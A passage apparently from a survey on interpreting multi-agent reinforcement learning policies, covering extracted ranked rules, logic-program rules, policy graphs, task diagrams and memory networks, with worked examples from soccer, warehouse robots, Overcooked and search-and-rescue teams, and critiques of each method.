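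The rules and this definition of conflict come from earlier work on speeding up learning. In *Argumentation Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Gao and Toni (2014) wrote down some soccer tactics and gave learning agents a small extra reward for following them. These agents played better throughout training than agents without the tactics, and ended up much better than hand-coded agents that simply obeyed them. *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2024) surveys another design, in which the agent itself consists of such rules and learning changes the probability that it accepts each one. Kazhdan and colleagues instead use the rules to describe agents that learned without them.

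The tactics are for Takeaway, the game of three learning takers against four hand-coded keepers. A taker can either tackle the ball holder or mark one of the other keepers, which means blocking the path of a pass. K1 is always the keeper with the ball, and K2, K3 and K4 are the others in order of distance from it, so the labels change hands as the ball moves. A taker should:

- tackle the ball if no other taker is closer to the ball holder
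- mark a keeper who is "open", with no taker close to the line of a pass
- mark a keeper who is far from all the takers
- mark a keeper if, seen from the ball holder, this taker is at the smallest angle to that keeper
- mark a keeper if this taker is the closest one to that keeper.

With three takers and three keepers to mark, that makes 39 rules. Forbidding duplicate actions suits this game because one taker is enough to mark one keeper, but it would be wrong for two robots that have to lift a beam together.

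### Learning the ranking

The algorithm receives the rules, a log of play and a default order of the rules from the user. It builds a graph with one node per rule:

1. For each logged step, find the rules whose conditions hold.
2. Separate the rules that give the action the agent took from those that give a different one.
3. Draw an arrow from every rule that agreed with the agent to every rule that did not. If the arrow already exists, add 1 to its weight.
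4. After the last step, delete all arrows with a weight below a threshold p. This is meant to remove cycles, in which each rule comes both before and after the others.
5. Sort the rules so that every remaining arrow points from a higher rule to a lower one. Where the arrows leave the order open, use the default order.

Suppose taker T1 has three rules. *Tackle* applies when T1 is closest to the ball holder, *Angle* makes T1 mark K2 when it has the smallest angle to K2, and *Distance* makes it mark K3 when it is closest to K3. The log has five steps:

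| Step | Rules that apply | What T1 did | Arrows that gain 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tackle, Angle | tackled | Tackle → Angle |
| 2 | Tackle, Angle, Distance | tackled | Tackle → Angle, Tackle → Distance |
| 3 | Angle, Distance | marked K2 | Angle → Distance |
| 4 | Angle, Distance | marked K2 | Angle → Distance |
| 5 | Tackle, Distance | marked K3 | Distance → Tackle |

Tackle → Angle and Angle → Distance now each have a weight of 2, while Tackle → Distance and Distance → Tackle each have a weight of 1. No order satisfies all four arrows. Setting p = 2 removes the two arrows with weight 1, which leaves the order Tackle, Angle, Distance. This ranking reproduces T1's action at every step except the fifth.

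With p = 1, the cycle remains and the rules cannot be sorted, while p = 3 removes every arrow and leaves only the user's default order. Because p applies to raw counts, if one rule beats another 500 times and loses 400 times, p has to exceed 400 to break that cycle, which also deletes every arrow between rules that rarely apply. Those rules then take their default positions, possibly at the top. Kazhdan and colleagues present p as a way to balance prior knowledge against the data, but a reader who sees only the finished ranking can't tell which of the two determined a rule's position.

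### From the ranking to an action

To choose an action, the extracted model collects all the rules whose conditions currently hold, including those for teammates. When two of them conflict, the higher-ranked rule attacks the lower one. The model then computes the grounded extension, which is the set of rules that survive all attacks. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) gives the procedure, which starts from the empty set and repeats a single step:

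E₀ = ∅, Eₖ₊₁ = all the rules that Eₖ defends

A set of rules defends a rule if each of the rule's attackers is attacked by some member of the set. An unattacked rule needs no defence, so E₁ contains exactly the unattacked rules. The rules they attack are excluded and can no longer block others, so later steps may add more rules. The procedure ends when a step adds none.

Suppose T1's *Angle* rule applies, and so do two lower-ranked rules for T2. The higher-ranked of these two makes T2 mark K2 because T2 is closest to K2. The other makes T2 mark K3 because T2 has the smallest angle to K3.

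If T1 is closest to the ball, *Tackle* also applies. No rule attacks it, so it is accepted and eliminates *Angle*, since T1 can't do both. *Angle* was the only rule blocking T2's first rule, which is to mark K2. That rule is now accepted and eliminates T2's second rule, so T1 tackles and T2 marks K2.

If T3 is closest to the ball instead, T1's *Tackle* rule doesn't apply. Its *Angle* rule is accepted, so T1 marks K2. This eliminates T2's rule for marking K2, so T2 marks K3. If T1 and T2 had each followed their own highest-ranked rule, both would have marked K2.

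Gao and Toni prove that the grounded extension never assigns two actions to one agent or the same action to two agents. Their proof assumes that all agents use the same ranking and know which of their teammates' rules apply. An agent can still end up with no action, as T2 would in the last example if its rule for K3 did not apply. Gao and Toni's hand-coded takers tackle the ball in that case.

In the study by Kazhdan and colleagues, the original takers learned independently, and none of them worked out its teammates' choices in this way. The explanation "T2 marks K3 because T1 has K2" may therefore describe the team's play well without describing T2's own policy.

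### Roles in the soccer team

Kazhdan and colleagues extracted a ranking for takers trained with SARSA(λ), a standard learning algorithm, whose value estimates came from a grid-based linear formula instead of a neural network. These were the highest-ranked rules for each taker's own actions:

| Rank | Taker 1 | Taker 2 | Taker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tackle | tackle | tackle |
| 2 | mark K3 (smallest angle) | mark K3 (smallest angle) | mark K4 (smallest angle) |
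| 3 | mark K2 (smallest angle) | mark K3 (closest) | mark K4 (closest) |
| 4 | mark K2 (closest) | mark K3 (open) | mark K4 (open) |
| 5 | mark K3 (closest) | mark K3 (far) | mark K4 (far) |

All three takers put tackling first. Otherwise, taker 1 deals with the two keepers nearest the ball, taker 2 with K3 and taker 3 with K4. Kazhdan and colleagues derive from this a possible strategy in which one taker goes for the ball while the other two spread out and block passes to distant keepers.

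The ranking is better evidence of whom each taker marks than of why. Taker 2's four marking rules all give the same action, so whenever two of them apply, either both match the logged action or neither does, and the algorithm never draws an arrow between them. Their order comes only from their arrows to and from other rules, or from the default order, so it is weak evidence of whether taker 2 marks K3 because K3 is open or because K3 is far away.

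MARLeME ranked the rules differently for a second team of takers. In *ORLA*, Otero, Craandijk and Bex (2023) trained new takers for the same game, varied the ball's starting position, and applied MARLeME to 1,000 matches. Taker 1's four highest rules were all about marking K4 and taker 3's were all about K3, with tackling fifth for both. Tackling still ranked first for taker 2, but the extracted rules matched fewer than half of its actions. The extraction method may not be at fault, because different training runs can produce different habits. In that case, the priority of tackling is specific to one trained team and is little evidence of how Takeaway should be played.

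### Seconds of play and milliseconds of computing

Kazhdan and colleagues also had the extracted rules play in place of the original takers for 1,000 episodes. An episode ends when a taker wins the ball or the ball leaves the field, so shorter episodes are better for the takers. Episodes averaged 10.71 seconds with the extracted team, about 12% longer than the 9.55 seconds with the original team. Otero and colleagues found a larger difference, with 12.16 seconds for their extracted team and 9.14 for the original. On a larger field than the takers had trained on, the extracted team took 19.96 seconds and the original team 14.99.

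Otero and colleagues' own method, ORLA, searches directly for a good ranking of the 39 rules. A neural network adds one rule at a time until all 39 are in order, the takers play a match with that ranking, and the network receives a higher reward for a shorter match. The resulting team averaged 9.23 seconds, almost the same as the original takers, with rules of the same form, so the rules themselves were not what limited performance. A version that ranked the five types of rule instead of the 39 individual rules averaged 8.67 seconds. Because the ranking is itself the policy, it is a fully faithful explanation of ORLA's own team, but not of the original takers.

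In their other test, Kazhdan and colleagues used Mountain Car, a single-agent task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They generated 1,200 rules automatically by dividing the car's position and velocity into 20 ranges each and pairing every combination with each of three actions. Episodes took 2.96 milliseconds on average with the extracted rules and 55.3 with the original neural network.

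In Mountain Car, the simulated car moves only when the program supplies its next action, so a program that computes actions faster completes the same drive in less time. Kazhdan and colleagues attribute the 18-fold difference to the simpler model's speed, so it does not mean that the rules drove better. A fair comparison would count the steps that the car needs to reach the top. The soccer simulator, by contrast, executes actions every 100 milliseconds, so times there do reflect how well the agents play. In the peer-reviewed version, Kazhdan and colleagues name Takeaway and cooperative navigation as their two case studies.

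### Learning the rules themselves

MARLeME can reorder its rules but can't write new ones. Inductive logic programming can write new rules, by searching for logical rules that account for a set of examples. Veronese and colleagues apply it to trained agents. The user supplies the predicates, the action names and the ranges of any numbers, such as distances. Each logged step becomes an example that contains the predicates true at that moment, the action that the rules must yield and all the other actions, which they must not. A program called ILASP then looks for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples. One rule it found for a warehouse robot was, in words, "go forward if you are carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north".

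Veronese and colleagues develop their measures on a single car at a road junction, but both of their main experiments involve multiple agents. In one, two robots deliver requested shelves in a small warehouse. The other is a version of the physical deception game. Each agent has its own rules, learned from its own observations, and the method has nothing like the grounded extension to resolve conflicts between agents.

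Their main measure, an action's activation rate, is how often the rules yield the action when the agent takes it. For the warehouse robots, the rate for the whole set of rules rose from about 8% to almost 30% during training, so even at the end the rules missed most of what the robots did. The rules captured loading a shelf better than moving. Veronese and colleagues attribute this to a robot's ability to replace one movement with others, such as a right turn with three left turns. The rules' vocabulary may be another reason. Its predicates cover what the robot is carrying and where the shelves, the goal and the other robot are, but not which way the robot faces. Unless "north" means "straight ahead", the rules cannot express whether going forward leads towards the shelf.

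A high activation rate would not be enough either, because the ASP rules are unranked and can yield several actions at once. A set of rules that yielded every action in every situation would score 100%.

To compare two agents, Veronese and colleagues put both in the same situation and calculate a semantic distance,

δ = 1 − |A₁ ∩ A₂| / |A₁ ∪ A₂|

where A₁ and A₂ are the sets of conclusions that follow from each agent's rules. It is 0 if the conclusions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. A syntactic distance applies the same formula to the conditions of the rules. The warehouse robots' conclusions became more alike during training, while the conditions of their rules did not. This is weak evidence about the robots, given how poorly the rules describe them. In the deception game, where the activation rates were higher, the two defenders were almost as different from each other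 as from the adversary. Veronese and colleagues suspect that each defender covers its own target, the sort of division of roles that Kazhdan and colleagues read off their rankings by eye.

Veronese and colleagues only compare the rules with logs, and don't test them in play or show them to people. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) does test extracted rules in play, though only for single agents. The rules form an ordered list in the programming language Prolog, and the first one that applies determines the action. Nine rules learned in an 8 × 8 grid, where the agent needs a key to open a door, achieved average returns of 0.947 in a 6 × 6 grid and 0.988 in a 16 × 16 grid. Decision trees that tested absolute coordinates, such as column 5, had returns of zero at the new sizes. The rules still work when the key is somewhere else because they refer to the key itself.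 In a pole-balancing task without any such objects, the rules achieved lower returns than decision trees in all fifteen runs.

### Reasons that nobody listed

The main objection to these interpreters is that they can find only reasons their designers have listed. It applies most strongly to MARLeME, because its user has to supply entire rules. Suppose a taker marks K3 whenever K3 is near the edge of the field. None of the 39 rules mentions the edge, so MARLeME credits whichever K3 rules apply at those moments, and the reader concludes that the taker marks K3 because K3 is open or far away. Unlike the procedure in *Bridging the Gap*, MARLeME does not warn that a rule is missing and ranks whatever rules it receives. Agreement with the log can still be high, as with the engineer who seemed to avoid rubble.

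Inductive logic programming weakens the objection, since the designer lists only predicates and the algorithm combines them. *EXPIL* (2024), a method for learning rule-based policies for games, also builds new predicates itself, a process called predicate invention, so it depends less on human experts. But someone still has to supply the basic concepts and work out what the invented predicates mean.

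Kazhdan and colleagues favor such rules because people can inspect them and algorithms can prove things about them, but they only inspected their own rankings by hand. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) used an algorithm to check a team's policies, with decision trees instead of ranked rules. They distilled the networks of five to seven simulated drones into trees and passed these to PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of specified events. The trees satisfied 16 of 18 required properties, including all five about safety. Their probability of a collision was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. When Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks, the safety figures differed from those for the trees by less than 0.6 percentage points.

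To keep the calculation manageable, they examined the drones in pairs and added up the results:

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide)

The inequality always holds, but the probabilities on its right-hand side depend on a model of the other drones' behaviour that Farooq and Iqbal estimated from recorded runs, so the result is not a strict guarantee. The sum also grows with the number of pairs. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that for a team of ten, it could exceed the 1% limit even if every pair were safe.

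Their trees had about 1,800 internal nodes per drone at a depth of 15, so a model that a computer can check may still be far too large for a person to read. Verification also does not always require a surrogate. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) covers methods that check a trained neural policy directly, although Farooq and Iqbal consider this intractable for communicating teams like theirs.

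Verifying the extracted rules does not answer the objection that they may leave out the agents' real reasons. A proof that the rules never send two takers to the same keeper would hold even if the list contained none of the takers' real reasons.

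## Graphs of abstract states that summarise a team and answer questions

A policy graph records both the action taken in a situation and the situation that follows, whereas trees and ranked rules give only the action. Each node describes the state using predicates chosen by the graph's builder, and each arrow is an action that led from one description to another, with an estimated probability. The method needs only black-box access and a log of play.

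### From a log to a graph

A program first replaces every logged state with its description, so that many different states become one node. It then counts n(s), the number of steps the agent spent in description s, and n(s, a, s′), the number of those steps on which it took action a and reached description s′. The probability on the arrow is

P(s′, a | s) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s)

Suppose a log covers two missions of the engineer, 100 steps in all, and the builder chooses two predicates. The first is whether any room is still unexplored ("searching" if so, "searched" if not). The second is whether the engineer's room contains rubble.

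| From | Steps | Action | To | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| searching, no rubble | 40 | move | searching, no rubble | 28 | 0.70 |
| | | move | searching, rubble | 10 | 0.25 |
| | | move | searched, rubble | 1 | 0.025 |
| | | move | searched, no rubble | 1 | 0.025 |
| searching, rubble | 10 | move | searching, no rubble | 8 | 0.80 |
| | | clear | searching, no rubble | 2 | 0.20 |
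| searched, rubble | 12 | clear | searched, no rubble | 9 | 0.75 |
| | | move | searched, no rubble | 3 | 0.25 |
| searched, no rubble | 38 | move | searched, no rubble | 27 | 0.71 |
| | | move | searched, rubble | 11 | 0.29 |

The probabilities of the transitions out of each description add up to 1. They reflect both the engineer's choices and everything else that happens in the building, including the medic's behaviour. If the medic explores the last room, the engineer's description changes from "searching" to "searched", whatever the engineer did. A graph built from missions with one medic may therefore predict badly when the engineer works with a different medic.

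### Three questions and a missing medic

In 2017, Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah devised a method for single robots that answers questions from such counts. Domènech i Vila and colleagues adapted it to a pair of agents in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, with one algorithm for each of three questions.

"What will you do when your room contains rubble?" covers two descriptions in the engineer's graph. The program averages over this set X, weighting each description by how often it occurred:

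P(a | X) = Σ P(a | s) · P(s) / Σ P(s), with both sums over the descriptions s in X

For clearing, this gives (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.12) / 0.22 = 0.5. The engineer therefore looks undecided, although it leaves most rubble during the search and clears most afterwards.

For "When do you clear rubble?", the program lists the descriptions in which clearing was the most frequent action. Here it lists only one, "searched, rubble". The answer omits the two times the engineer cleared rubble during the search.

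To answer "Why did you not clear the rubble?", the program needs a particular description, such as "searching, rubble". It looks for similar descriptions in which clearing was the most frequent action and lists the predicates that differ. Here it finds "searched, rubble", so it answers that some room is still unexplored.

Now suppose that the builder adds a third predicate, whether the medic is in a neighbouring room, and that the 22 steps with rubble divide like this:

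| | Medic next door | Medic further away |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | cleared 2 of 2 times | moved on 8 of 8 times |
| Searched | cleared 9 of 9 times | moved on 3 of 3 times |

In this log, the engineer clears rubble exactly when the medic is close enough to use the room. Exploration seemed to matter only because the medic was nearby more often once the search was over. The answer to "Why did you not clear the rubble?" changes to "because the medic is not next door". The smaller graph's probabilities were all correct, but a reader would have taken the wrong reason from it.

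### What the cooks' graphs contained

Domènech i Vila and colleagues built their graphs for agents in five Overcooked kitchens, using up to ten predicates. One gives the object the cook is holding, and another the state of the pot (empty, waiting for onions, cooking or finished). Six more give the next action on the quickest way to the onions, tomatoes, dishes, pot, serving counter and soup. Only the last two concern the partner, giving the object in the partner's hands and the partner's direction as one of eight compass points.

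The graphs were much larger with both partner predicates. The number of descriptions rose from 2,663 to 8,566 in a kitchen with narrow corridors and from 1,793 to 4,392 in the kitchen divided by a barrier.

Domènech i Vila and colleagues made two versions of each graph. The greedy version keeps only the most frequent action for each description, and the stochastic version keeps every action with its probability. When the graphs chose actions in place of the original agents, the greedy version consistently scored higher than the originals in two kitchens but failed in the one with narrow corridors, where the stochastic version scored almost as well as the originals. The greedy version may have failed there because a cook with only one action per description can repeat a blocked move forever. The researchers recommend the stochastic version for explanations. As with the traffic-light trees,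 the greedy version's higher scores may only mean that it captured a different policy, as *Intention-aware policy graphs* also cautions.

Some of the answers were easy to follow, such as that a cook holding soup in front of the serving counter would interact with it 94% of the time. Others were harder to follow. The question "When do you interact?" returned a list of 159 descriptions. When the researchers asked why a cook with a dish had not gone up, the answer was that the cook would have done so if the pot and the counter had been to the right and the soup above. They concede that such an output "is arguably not an explanation", though it may help someone to find one.

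These sample answers come from graphs without either partner predicate, so none of them mentions the other cook. The surrogates needed the partner's direction in the divided kitchen, which is indirect evidence that the original agent's choices also depended on the partner. It does not show how the agent used that information, or whether the two cooks had anything like a plan. Even the full graph contains only the partner's position and what it is holding, not what it is about to do.

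In *pgeon applied to Overcooked-AI to explain agents’ behaviour*, Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2024) present a software library that builds such graphs from a simulator or recorded logs and highlights the current node while the agent plays. They consider policy graphs also suitable for people and other imperfect decision-makers, because the method does not assume that the agent has a single goal or pursues it efficiently.

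### Small graphs, large graphs and unseen descriptions

*Intention-aware policy graphs* measures the trade-off between small and large graphs with entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify what happens next. It splits the entropy of each description into uncertainty about the agent's action and uncertainty about the world's response:

H(s) = Hₐ(s) + H_w(s)

In the engineer's first graph, the action part averages 0.17 bits per step. Adding the medic predicate reduces it to zero, because each description then determines the action. Extra predicates usually increase the world part, because there is more to predict. Here, the addition is whether the medic will be next door after the engineer's move.

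A graph can have low entropy and still be unreliable. In the engineer's larger graph, the claim that the engineer clears rubble during the search when the medic is near is based on two steps in the log. A builder can keep adding predicates until every description occurs only once. The action entropy is then zero, and the graph just copies the log. *Intention-aware policy graphs* adds that the situations that most need explaining are often rare, so they run short of data first when the builder splits the data more finely.

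For a description that is not in the graph, Domènech i Vila and colleagues use the nearest descriptions, provided they differ in only one predicate. Every predicate counts the same, so a change in the direction of the onions matters as much as a change from a cooking pot to a finished one. Suppose that the two steps during the search with rubble and the medic next door had been missing from the engineer's log. Three recorded descriptions differ from the missing one in a single predicate:

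| Nearest descriptions | Steps | Action |
|---|---|---|
| searched, rubble, medic next door | 9 | clear |
| searching, rubble, medic further away | 8 | move |
| searching, no rubble, medic next door | 13 | move |

The program would predict clearing with a probability of 30% (9/30), although the engineer cleared the rubble both times. If there is no description within that distance, the program gives every action the same probability. A reader could conclude that the agent acts at random, when the program just has no data. For "why not" questions, the program at least returns no explanation in that case.

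In the Overcooked tests, unseen descriptions were usually rare, and the stochastic surrogates spent at most 3.2% of their steps in them. But in the divided kitchen, a greedy surrogate spent 30.6% of its steps in unseen descriptions when it had only one of the two partner predicates, compared with 0.3% when it had both. The surrogates played in the same kitchens as the original agents, so these figures are weak evidence of how common unseen descriptions would be in a new kitchen.

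"Why not" questions pose a deeper problem because they ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If the agent never took an action in some situation, there is no record of that action's effects there. *Intention-aware policy graphs* considers true answers to such questions out of reach for policy graphs, because they require a causal model as well as statistics.

### Adding purposes to the graph

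The answers so far concern only the next action. *Intention-aware policy graphs* extends them to the agent's purposes, which the user proposes as hypotheses. A desire d consists of a set of descriptions and an action the agent would want to take in them. The intention I_d(s) is the probability that the agent, starting from s, will eventually fulfil the desire, calculated by summing the probabilities of all paths that lead to its fulfilment.

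Suppose someone suspects that the engineer wants to clear rubble even during the search. Let I₁ be the intention in "searching, no rubble" and I₂ the intention in "searching, rubble". In the searched descriptions it is zero, because the search is over. The first graph gives

I₁ = 0.70 · I₁ + 0.25 · I₂

I₂ = 0.20 + 0.80 · I₁

so I₁ = 0.5 and I₂ = 0.6. The user also sets a commitment threshold, which is the lowest probability at which the program may attribute an intention to the agent. At a threshold of 0.55, the engineer has this intention only in rooms with rubble. Raising the threshold makes the attributed intentions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour without an explanation.

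An action makes sense for a desire if it is likely to raise the intention. Moving on from rubble lowers it from 0.6 to 0.5, so this desire cannot explain the move. If the user proposes no other desire, such as exploring every room, the move appears unintentional. As with predicates and rules, the builder will notice a missing desire only by looking for it, but here the builder can start with the unexplained steps.

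In one Overcooked example, the program gave a cook a 0.82 probability of serving soup and listed the steps: take the soup from the pot, go right, go down, serve. Some of the results also bear on teamwork. In the kitchen where the cooks would gain from specialising, one trained agent regularly added onions and never served. That fits a division of labour with its partner, although the graph of one cook cannot confirm it. (*Intention-aware policy graphs* has a successor for a single vehicle, *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025).)

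### One graph for the whole team

Boggess, Kraus and Feng put all the agents into one graph. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each node lists which predicates hold for each agent, and each arrow is a joint action. With three robots and six predicates, there are 2¹⁸ (262,144) possible joint descriptions. In their search-and-rescue example, the trained team reached 63 of these, with 577 transitions between them.

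That is still too many to read, so the program summarises the graph by its most probable path from the start to the completion of all tasks. It gives each transition with probability p the length −log p. Adding up lengths then corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest path is the most probable one, and Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest routes, finds it. The program keeps only the steps on which an agent completed a task:

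| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying robot | rescue victim | | fight fire |
| Ground robot 1 | | remove obstacle | |
| Ground robot 2 | rescue victim | remove obstacle | |

Two robots with the same task in the same column worked together. The path behind this chart has eight descriptions and seven transitions between them. If each transition had a probability of 70%, the whole path would have a probability of only 8%. The most probable path also may not have the most common order of tasks, because many less probable paths may share another order. The chart therefore shows a possible mission, but not necessarily a typical one.

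To answer "When do these agents do this?", the program separates the joint descriptions in which the action occurred at least once from those in which it never did. It then applies the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which merges descriptions that differ in one predicate and looks for the shortest logical formula that is true of the first group and false of the second. In the engineer's larger graph, clearing occurred in "searching, rubble, medic next door" and in "searched, rubble, medic next door". These differ only in the search predicate, so they merge into "rubble here and medic next door". The list of 159 descriptions in Overcooked had no short condition like this.

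Counting an action that occurred even once can change the answer. With this method, the answer from the engineer's first graph would be that the engineer clears rubble whenever there is rubble in its room. With the rule of Domènech i Vila and colleagues, which requires clearing to be the most frequent action, the answer is "only after the search". Neither answer is wrong, because the first describes what the engineer sometimes does and the second describes what it usually does.

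The formula also only has to fit the joint descriptions that occurred, so it may have unsupported implications for situations that the team never reached.

For "why not" questions, the program compares the situation the user chose with those in which the action occurred. For "what" questions, it counts actions. For both of these and for "when" questions, a relevance filter uses the builder's knowledge of the task. If a rescue takes one flying and one ground robot, the filter keeps only the predicates about the victim and looks for joint actions in which both robots take part. Without the filter, answers can include conditions about the fire and the obstacle, which have nothing to do with the rescue. One such answer was that the flying robot rescues the victim when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 does not detect the fire, or does not detect the obstacle.

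The filter also makes the computation feasible, since the running time of Quine–McCluskey grows exponentially with the number of predicates. These are the times for "when" questions on a laptop:

| Domain | Agents | Joint descriptions | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 3 | 63 | 72 ms | 1.2 ms |
| Search and rescue | 5 | 839 | over an hour | 74 ms |
| Foraging for food | 9 | 482 | over an hour | 200 ms |
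| Warehouse | 19 | 114 | over an hour | 3.9 s |

Each summary took less than a second. But because of the filter, part of the explanation comes from the builder and not from the policy. For example, the builder typed in the requirement that two robots cooperate. If the flying robot really held back because of the fire, the filter would delete the evidence. The filter can also make answers to "what" questions misleading. One answer was that the flying robot "is most likely to rescue the victim" when it detects one. Since the filter had removed moving and waiting before the count, the answer would be the same even if the robot usually waited.

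### Checking an order that the user proposes

A user may have a different order of tasks in mind from the one in the chart. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* tests whether the team's policy could produce it. The joint graph now records only which agent has completed which task. The program turns the user's order into a logical formula,

P_{>0} [◇(τ₁ ∧ ◇(τ₂ ∧ ◇τ₃))]

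where each τ is a task with the agents assigned to it and ◇ means "eventually". In words, there is a non-zero probability that τ₁ happens, then τ₂ at some later point, then τ₃. PRISM, the program that Farooq and Iqbal used for their drones, searches the graph for a path that satisfies the formula.

If there is no such path, the log may be incomplete, so the program runs the policy again from selected points in the graph. It starts where the team has already completed as much of the proposed order as possible, and among those points it prefers the ones with the fewest samples. In the experiments it made ten such runs of up to 50 steps. A negative answer can still be wrong. If 5% of runs from those points would follow the proposed order, all ten runs would miss it about 60% of the time.

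If the order still fails, the program finds the first task that no path reaches and compares the descriptions in which the team completed that task with all the others. It states the missing condition, corrects the proposal and checks again. One proposal was that robots I and II remove an obstacle, then robot I rescues the victim, then robots II and III fight the fire. The program reported two faults:

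- The team has to fight the fire before it removes the obstacle.
- Robot I needs robot III's help with the victim.

With both corrections, the order was feasible. "Has to" here describes only the team behaviour that the program observed. The program would produce the same sentence for a team that could remove the obstacle first but never learned to. An operator who reads the sentence as a fact about the building may give up on a plan that another team could carry out.

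A positive answer is also less certain than the researchers state. They say that a feasible order in the graph must be feasible for the policy, but a description lists the completed tasks and not their order, so the graph can join parts of different runs. Suppose that in one mission the engineer clears the north room, then the south room, and the medic treats a victim in the south. In another, the engineer clears the south room, then the north room, and the medic treats a victim in the north. Once both rooms are clear, the two missions have the same description. The graph therefore contains a path in which the engineer clears north, then south, and the medic treats the victim in the north. The team may never do this if the medic always follows the engineer.

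The tests covered search and rescue, foraging, a warehouse, and a world in which some agents stand on pressure plates to open doors for others. Feasible orders took between 0.8 and 24.4 seconds to check. Infeasible orders took longer, up to 126.8 seconds for nine agents, because of the extra runs and the explanations.

### Summaries when nobody has a common clock

The agents have no common clock, so their records can't be lined up to build a joint graph. Boggess and colleagues instead start from each agent's own list of completed tasks. They assume that agents who share a task complete it at the same moment, which lets them line up the lists at shared tasks but nowhere else.

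Suppose the medic and the engineer also have two jobs that need both of them, lifting a beam and carrying a stretcher. Their lists are:

- Engineer: clear the hall, lift the beam, clear the stairs, carry the stretcher.
- Medic: bandage a leg, lift the beam, carry the stretcher.

The algorithm goes through the engineer's list and draws a node for each task, with an arrow to the next one. From the medic's list, it adds a node for the leg and an arrow from there to the beam. The beam and the stretcher already have nodes, so it adds the medic's name to them and draws an arrow between them. Finally, it deletes every arrow that a longer path makes unnecessary. The arrow from the beam to the stretcher goes, since the path through the stairs already puts them in that order. The result is a Hasse diagram, the standard drawing of a partial order:

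```
hall (engineer) ─┐
                 ├─> beam (both) ─> stairs (engineer) ─> stretcher (both)
leg (medic) ─────┘
```

The hall and the leg both come before the beam, but no path connects the hall and the leg, so their order is unknown. Boggess and colleagues prove that each agent's tasks appear in the right order along every path, and that at least one path contains all of that agent's tasks.

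To answer questions, the program collects diagrams from many runs. It treats tasks connected by a path as certain and tasks without a path between them as uncertain. For example, it can answer that after clearing the hall, the agents lift the beam, and the medic may bandage a leg. For "when" and "why not" questions, it again uses Quine–McCluskey, with "must" for certain conditions and "may" for uncertain ones.

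However, the program can use "may" both when one task depends on another and when the two are unrelated. It would report that someone may need to bandage the leg before the engineer clears the hall, even if neither task affects the other. More runs do not solve this, because the agents still have no common clock. In a search-and-rescue world with nine agents and seven tasks, a "when" answer contained nine certain conditions and two uncertain ones, which a person can use. In a warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, it contained no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones, which accurately reflects the records but is no use for planning.

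The researchers tested teams that had trained together and teams whose agents had trained separately, in the same four kinds of world as before, with up to nine agents. Summarising 100 runs took less than a second, and so did each answer. (In user studies of all three methods by Boggess, Kraus and Feng, participants answered more questions correctly than with the comparison methods.)

For the nine agents in search and rescue, the diagram had eight nodes, while a set of separate policy graphs, one per agent, had 534. This comparison favours the diagram, because it covers a single run while the separate graphs cover all 100. To describe what a team generally does, Boggess and colleagues suggest a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. In search and rescue, however, each of the 100 runs produced a different diagram, so the most frequent diagram described only one run. The diagrams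 had only six distinct arrow counts, which Boggess and colleagues take as a sign of regular structure, but two diagrams with the same number of arrows can put the tasks in different orders.

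## Memory networks that condense joint action sequences

The task diagrams of Boggess and colleagues require tasks that an agent can finish and record. The strategy in a StarCraft battle may instead consist of many small moves and shots. One example is focus fire, which *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) defines as allied units jointly attacking and killing the enemy units one after another.

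A decision tree might explain a tank's shot by saying that enemy 1 is in range. The same explanation can be true for all four tanks in a team and still leave out their strategy, because enemy 2 may also be in range. To recognise focus fire, a reader has to compare all four tanks at the same step and then notice that they switch to the next enemy together.

*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents an interpreter for patterns of this kind. It stores recorded games in a memory network and condenses them into a timetable of joint actions, using only the agents' actions, the time steps and the result of each game. Because it doesn't use the states, a timetable can show that the tanks spread out at step 4, but not what in the situation made them do so.

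Wang, Subagdja and colleagues designed the memory network, which they called EM-ART, and tested it on battles fought by a computer-controlled character in a shooting game (*Neural modeling of episodic memory*, 2012). Wai, Geng and colleagues first applied it to a trained team, four siege tanks fighting four others (*Towards Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, 2023). They then extended it to a mission of 254 steps through eight strategic points (*Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, 2024). For single agents, Blakeman and Mareschal had already used a memory of past episodes to pick out key decisions (*Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, 2022). New agents learned faster when they received these explanations.

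### Inputs, events and episodes

The network belongs to a family based on adaptive resonance theory. Such networks sort inputs into categories and create a new category whenever no existing one fits. MEASE has three layers:

- The input layer holds the agents' actions and the time step, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- The event layer has one node for each category of event, where an event is a joint action at a certain time.
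- The episode layer has one node for each category of whole game, including whether the team won.

When a new event arrives, the network finds the stored event that resembles it most and tests the match separately for the actions and the time:

m = |x ∧ w| / |x| ≥ ρ

Here x is the new input and w is the stored pattern. The symbol ∧ means taking the smaller of the two numbers at each position, and the bars mean adding up the values across positions. The threshold ρ is called the vigilance. If the candidate fails either test, the network tries the next candidate. If every candidate fails, it stores the input as a new category.

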